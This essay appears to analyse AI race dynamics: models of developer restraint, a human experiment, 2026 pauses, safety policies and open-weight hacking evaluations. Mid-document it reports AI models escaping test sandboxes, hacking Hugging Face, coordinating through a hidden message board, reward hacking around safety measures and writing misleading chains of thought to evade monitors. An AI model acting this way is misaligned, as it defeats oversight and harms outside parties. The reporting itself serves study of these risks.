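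Both models assume that a disaster would hurt everyone. If it hurt only the developer that caused it, holding back would protect that developer whether or not it won. With no lead and otherwise the same numbers, the threshold for *C* would fall from 8.9 to about 3.2, assuming the developer gained nothing from a rival's failure. Companies should therefore be more willing to accept handicaps that prevent lawsuits or damage to their own systems than ones that prevent a global catastrophe.

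### Restraint that rivals can see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange as evidence that each company would like to slow down only if its rivals did the same.

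In a race that lasts for years, a developer can watch its rivals and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The less advanced firm adds nothing to this risk.

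In the paper's "pacing strategy", a firm that is behind always races. The leader may race until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance at speed *g*, and the risk is zero. If the firms are level with each other but slightly ahead of safety research, they wait for it. If safety research is too far behind, they race, because waiting would not be worthwhile.

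Whether this strategy is an equilibrium depends on how danger compares with profit. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. The effective hazard, *λ*, summarises the risk of disaster when both firms race from the point where they are level with safety research.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, with no lasting restraint |
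| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not constant racing |

For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but racing is still the best choice for a firm that expects the other to race whatever happens. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its expected profits if it slows down against a rival that races regardless. Faster progress in safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

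The leader in this model doesn't need to keep its lead. It lets the follower catch up, because the follower will then also have a reason to slow down. This weakens Bostrom's premise where a developer can drop its restraint as soon as a rival stops holding back. A developer can switch off classifiers within a day, but to undo the filtering of training data it would have to retrain its AI model.

The strategy works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can secretly race and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half, a year of secret racing produces a lead worth six months of racing. Pacing can be sustained at any delay when the hazard is very high, only up to a maximum delay when the hazard is intermediate, and not at all when it is below the lower limit.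 With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the maximum delay is seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Racing remains an equilibrium for every delay, so openness about internal models makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could reveal progress before release.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, the speed of detection matters even more. If firms immediately see when a rival stops, they don't race forever once the danger is high enough, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If detection is very slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection can also do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms have too little trust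 that a rival would ever stop, they race until disaster strikes.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge increases the danger because teams choose a safety level only once. They can use what they know to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but not to reward a rival's restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Publishing a test score that shows a rival is close behind may therefore encourage a race, while evidence that the rival has slowed down may help end one.

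### One careful laboratory among several

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one laboratory achieves by slowing down alone. In its model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. The laboratories share the risk of catastrophe, and each has a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it reaches that goal early.

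When all three laboratories spend 50% on capability research, they arrive after 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. These illustrative starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table shows what happens if one laboratory cuts its share and the others respond in their own best interest. The delays and the chances of winning the prize follow from Gan's formulas.

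| Careful laboratory's research share | Its delay behind the others | Its chance of the prize | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 months | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 14 months | 15% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 49 months | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is best for the three laboratories as a group. If only one adopts it, risk falls 27% as much as it would if all three did, and that laboratory almost certainly loses the prize. The other two slow down from 50% to 35%, which is not nearly enough to make up for its loss.

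A laboratory that began with a ten-month lead could cut its share to 10% and still arrive at about the same time as the others, but it would lose its lead and, with it, some of its chance of winning the prize. In Gan's model, a year's head start over one rival multiplies the odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A year's head start over two rivals raises the chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

Capability research and risk also rise sharply with the number of laboratories. Two laboratories spend 11% on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four. This supports Bostrom's concern about having more developers near the frontier. But part of the increase in research comes from Gan's assumption that each laboratory causes a smaller share of the total danger when there are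 more of them. If each adds a fixed amount of danger instead, the total risk still rises in his examples, but laboratories do not necessarily race harder.

Gan disagrees with Bostrom about openness, at least in an ideal case. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability, none can get ahead by working faster. A laboratory that speeds up also speeds up the others, so it has to take the whole increase in danger into account. In equilibrium, the three laboratories slow to the pace that is best for them as a group.

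Bostrom considered a leader that needs to be well ahead of its rivals to be careful, whereas Gan's laboratories become careful because none of them can get ahead. The two arguments are compatible, but Gan's depends on very strict conditions. If laboratories publish late or keep some research private, they can get ahead again, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can read whatever the others publish. Partial openness may therefore shrink a careful leader's advantage without ending the race.

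### An experiment with human players

These models assume that players work out their best choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who each played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds.

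A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose all their points, while the loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

After the first round, participants made the unsafe choice 58% of the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was about 56% in both groups. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which made the unsafe choice 64% of the time. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

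The result in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. If both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the effect was in the opposite direction. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but the difference was not significant.

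The rival's behaviour predicted unsafe choices much better. In one of the simpler versions, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint depends on what each side sees the other doing. But the experiment can't show that the rival's choice caused the response, because each choice also reflected what had happened earlier in the game.

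*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to language models and found that they differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Neither experiment tests a danger shared by everyone, since only the winner could suffer a setback. Company executives also have far more than £2 at stake and must answer to boards, investors and regulators.

### Prizes, uncertain leads and customers

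Several of the models assume that only the first developer to finish wins a valuable prize. So far, AI developers have sold competing products at the same time, and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal. A developer can accept a handicap more easily when less depends on winning. In Gan's model, halving the importance of arriving early reduces the share the three laboratories devote to capability research from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The premise that a developer needs a lead to accept a handicap is therefore most convincing if the first company to reach some level of AI can shut out the rest. Bostrom had this possibility in mind when he wrote about superintelligence, but it need not apply to a chatbot that refuses requests about viruses.

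Developers also don't know their lead exactly. Suppose a front-runner in Roussel and colleagues' contest believes its lead is 0.3, which would give it an 82% chance of winning while holding back. If the lead is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the chance is only 67%. Researchers' assumptions about real leads vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to slow a leading laboratory, assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Bostrom estimated any current lead at a few months. In Gan's contest, a three-month head start over two equally matched rivals raises the chance of winning only from 33% to 39%.

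In most of the models, safety also slows the developer itself. This assumption fits a slower system or a pause in research, but it fits limits that apply only to customers less well, because the developer's own staff can keep using the unrestricted model. A developer may therefore be able to adopt such limits even with almost no technical lead.

In Gan's model, laboratories that do less capability research have more computing power for customers but earn nothing from it. A laboratory that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. A real company could sell the freed computing power and buy more chips with the income, which would recover part of those four months.

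If customers prefer the safer product, the handicap can disappear. If a company's spending on computing rises in proportion to its sales, a safeguard that adds 1% to its computing needs pays for itself by increasing sales by about 1%, and one that adds 20% has to increase them by about 20%. With enough extra sales, the company could adopt the safeguard even if it were behind its rivals. This is more plausible for alignment training than for a limit that removes something customers want, unless other customers value the protection enough to replace the lost sales.

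## What leading developers have given up while competing

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some delays for safety in 2026 while competing closely with each other. The clearest case came that August, when OpenAI stopped part of its training even though Anthropic did not.

### OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving one another notes on a message board the company did not know about. OpenAI responded by stopping much of the research in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet.

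The second trigger was OpenAI's warning on 7 August that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development of such a model, so the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring to more of its work.

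On 18 August, OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved and gather more evidence that they were aligned. Safety and alignment research had priority among the Astra workloads still waiting to move to more secure environments. Other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI acknowledged a "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delayed training or the continuing cost of monitoring.

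OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the warning. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after barring internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. If the second pause began soon after the incident, it lasted about three to seven weeks.

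OpenAI put a training run on hold in August and resumed that kind of training in October, so the hold had probably ended by then. It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out the run as originally planned.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI might have missed these weaknesses if it had resumed training as soon as the defences were installed, so the extra time probably improved safety somewhat.

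Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause is evidence that a leading developer can stop important training for several weeks, and that a commitment made in advance can influence its decisions. But OpenAI also had reasons of its own to act. Its models had just attacked another company, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI might not have responded the same way to a danger that threatened only people outside the company.

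The pauses are weak evidence about whether a leading company would accept a long or permanent handicap. Two weeks would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, far less than the delay of about three years that Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown would cause. The monitoring and the ban on internet access during training are better evidence, because OpenAI intended them to outlast the pauses. They suggest that a leading company will accept a lasting handicap if it is fairly small. Neither measure required OpenAI to sell a model much weaker than its rivals'.

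### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic announced that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing was therefore that it was already safe enough, rather than that it would fall behind competitors.

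Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The testers had accidentally left them connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined one part of Anthropic's case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will take over AI research and make it advance too fast to control. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. This supports Anthropic's view of the immediate danger from automated research, though it also suggests the company had less time than it thought.

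Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than stopping for a fixed period. By that definition, Anthropic had no need to pause if it already met the standard. Outsiders could not easily check whether it did, and they could not tell how much competition had influenced its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to avoid delays, yet OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after Anthropic had ruled out a pause.

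### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety policies also provide evidence, because they set out in advance what a company will do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's policy has changed the most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment also covered deployment.

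Anthropic dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it is not ahead of its competitors. An Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.4, in force since July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

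The earlier promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the change from within Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the essay accepts that many people read the policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

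Anthropic now expects to pause only if it has a lead, a condition that closely resembles Bostrom's argument. It also resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, except that Anthropic has no assurance that its rivals will slow down once they catch up. Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and if three companies each adopted such a condition and believed they were second, none would have to pause.

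In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

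That last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies have such a clause, neither may let its safeguards become weaker than the other's. But a third company with almost no safeguards could give both grounds to weaken theirs, if they judged that overall risk would not rise much.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them. This condition leaves the company more freedom than OpenAI's clause does, because Google DeepMind can reconsider even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

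The three companies therefore reserved the right to do less if others did less, although Anthropic's condition concerns its position in the race and the other two companies' conditions concern rivals' safeguards. The companies also enforce these policies themselves. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

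Policies can also become outdated. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly defined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In at least one respect, the slowdown went further than the old framework required, because OpenAI now wanted stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

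### Models that stay inside the company

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a much larger sacrifice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely.

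The sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and some have hidden it completely or written a misleading chain of thought to satisfy the people checking it. This would weaken monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August, which partly relies on reading what a model writes as it works.

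Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how widespread these views are or examine the tests behind them. But the companies' replies show that both expect safety measures to slow them down. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

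One option under discussion is to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. A company that did this would lose sales and the chance to learn from how customers use the models. But its own researchers could still use them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

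If older models bring in enough money, a company might even extend its lead by using its best model for research while selling weaker ones. Mills also describes a compromise in which customers would get products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, but not full access to the model.

An internal model can still do harm outside the company, as when unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its own responsibility starts in training. OpenAI has also adopted separate safeguards for models that only its staff use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring for these models.

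Keeping models internal would also make it harder for competitors to see one another's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models reveals a lasting acceleration. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy would make joint restraint harder to sustain unless companies let independent evaluators inspect their work.

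### What a month costs when AI speeds up research

METR has done an inspection of this kind at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data.

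METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

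Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier results or because it tunes its models less closely to such tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year.

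Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore limit what a company reveals about its risks, even when the company gives evaluators unusually good access.

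Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power used to provide a third to a half of all progress and kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

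Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the amount of work. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimated that methods were improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much work. She raised this to about ten times as much work because ideas get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from internal models at about twelvefold.

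A company that stopped using its own AI would therefore slow its research considerably. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. For each month without AI, the company would lose about twelve days of progress at the current pace. Losing only the newest model would slow research less, because researchers could go back to an older one. OpenAI's second pause sacrificed more progress than a halt in training alone would have, because it also interrupted internal use of the most advanced models.

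When research is faster, a complete pause loses a developer more progress, but not necessarily more time. If each developer's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, a developer that stops for a month reaches every later stage one month late, so its lead shrinks by a month however fast research is moving. At twice the old pace, though, a rival that keeps working gains as much capability during that month as it used to gain in two. If the pace doubled again, a one-month lag would equal four months of progress at the old rate.

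The same is true of a handicap that slows research. If a developer starts level with its rival but works at 90% of its speed, after twelve months it will be where the rival was after 10.8 months. That lag of 1.2 months is the same whether or not research is accelerating, but the gap in capability is larger if it is. Customers comparing two products will notice that gap, and so will defenders whose AI has to stop a stronger attacker.

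Faster research also shortens existing leads. A follower that would have needed six months to reach the leader's present level needs only three if research goes twice as fast. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example would then no longer fit into the lead, unless AI also doubled the speed of safety research.

We can't tell from METR's figures whether it does, because they come mainly from tasks with clear answers. Some safety work also has clear answers, such as searching a training environment for security flaws, which OpenAI already uses its models to do. Judging whether a model is concealing its intentions is harder to automate, especially if the developer doesn't trust the AI doing the judging. If safety research became only 1.3 times as fast, six months of control work would take about four and a half months, but the lead would have fallen to three months.

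Under Anthropic's own policy, the warning threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress or the company expects it to. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had probably already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

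Cotra also calculated that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the winner-takes-all situation in which Bostrom's second premise is most convincing. The pauses of 2026 came before any company was close to winning that much, so they are a poor guide to what companies would do then.

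## How open release of weights affects the option

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so they can decide how long each capability limit lasts. Other developers publish their weights. Publishing weights shortens leads in the race, because anyone able to run a published model gets its abilities without training it. It also weakens capability limits, because a developer can't screen requests or choose users for a copy that runs on someone else's computers.

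Bostrom's argument is only about leads, but openness can reduce a laboratory's lead, its control over a model, or both. A laboratory that publishes its algorithms but keeps its weights private loses some of its lead but no control over the model. Publishing the weights of a mediocre model gives up control over that model without helping any serious rival.

### What release does to a lead

Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier. Any company with enough chips can start from that model, so the leader can't be more than four months ahead of such a company, even if the company has never trained a large model itself. The leader's real lead is the smaller of two gaps:

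lead = min(gap to the best closed rival, gap to the best open-weight model).

The leading developers have recently been closer in capability to a closed rival than to open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, neither company had a lead that open release could shorten. If either company refuses to make its models less capable on its own, competition with the other is a more immediate reason than open release.

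Open release has a greater effect on how many companies can compete. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and released a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, both models use the same base model, and all of the improvement came from training after pre-training. Another company with enough computing power and good practice tasks could have attempted the same with the published weights. Open release therefore lets more companies work near the frontier, which increases the danger in most of the race models.

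Open release also gives customers an alternative to closed models. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. A closed developer that makes its product slower or more restrictive risks losing customers to a cheaper model that they can adapt as they like.

The gap between open and closed models doesn't measure the effect of release itself. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, Moonshot would have been just as close to Anthropic, but companies and individuals who can't train such a model would have been further behind.

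### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. These figures show no steady trend.

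Other researchers find longer gaps using different tests. Epoch AI calculated the average gap since January 2026 on its general index, for which it had earlier estimated three months. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap for hacking.

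| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
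| AISI | Hacking, models of spring and early summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A gap of a few months can still make a noticeable difference to users. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a 4.4-month lead can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

The four-month gap can also be expressed as an overhead. Capacity for AI agents has recently doubled every 5.4 months, so in four months it grows by a factor of 2^(4/5.4), or about 1.7. A closed developer at the frontier could therefore accept an overhead of up to about 70% before the best open-weight model caught up. OpenAI's monitoring, which has an overhead of 20%, would use about a third of the four months.

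All these estimates use closed models that the public or the testers could access. Raschka notes that laboratories may have achieved the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased models, so their technical lead over open-weight models is probably longer than any figure in the table. The table is a better guide to competition for customers than to the technical lead.

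### The government tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the model's hacking abilities. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

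In one of the tests, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

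The institutes also used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result on the test is making the browser run any code the attacker wants, which the US models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and K3 did for none.

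K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. So although K3 was much weaker at hacking, someone without special access might have got more hacking help from it than from a stronger model that refused.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

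### Why the gap differs by skill

K3 was about three months behind closed models on Raschka's general index but looked much further behind on these hacking tests, partly because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *r*, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes 32 steps with probability *r*³². A completion rate of 10%, like K3's, requires *r* to be about 93%, while a rate of 70% requires about 99%. This is a simplification, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can recover from mistakes.

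The security company Irregular found the same pattern when it ran K3 on its own computers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks. K3 was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025. But it completed none of the open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular concluded that K3 was limited more by unreliability over long operations than by a lack of knowledge. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 also fit this explanation. The model matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on the simulated network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

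Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may have contributed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Fable to train K3. The Decoder suggested that this could explain K3's uneven abilities, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the copied material would contain few answers to them. If that is right, classifiers on a closed model both stop its users from misusing it and keep the blocked skill from spreading to models trained on its answers. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the protection would end once a rival trained the skill directly.

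Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Yet Barry places it six to seven months behind closed models on an index that combines several hacking tests, so a model can lead at one part of hacking while remaining well behind at others.

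Whether an open-weight model is further behind the frontier in hacking or in overall ability can depend on the choice of test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's overall ability in June 2026 was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026, so by those comparisons it was closer to the frontier in hacking. Developers can also tune models for tests whose questions are public, which may explain why open-weight models look much better on public tests than on private ones.

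When AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, it warned that they might not repeat the large jumps closed models had made in April. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held and that the hacking ability available in open-weight models had risen.

### What happens to the limits after release

Classifiers, monitoring and gated access stay on the developer's servers when weights are released. Only trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge come with the weights. Further training can undo both, though filling the gaps usually takes longer.

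On 14 August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks. Axios reported that in the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also screened requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Once people could run the model themselves, Z.ai could no longer enforce the screening or monitoring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

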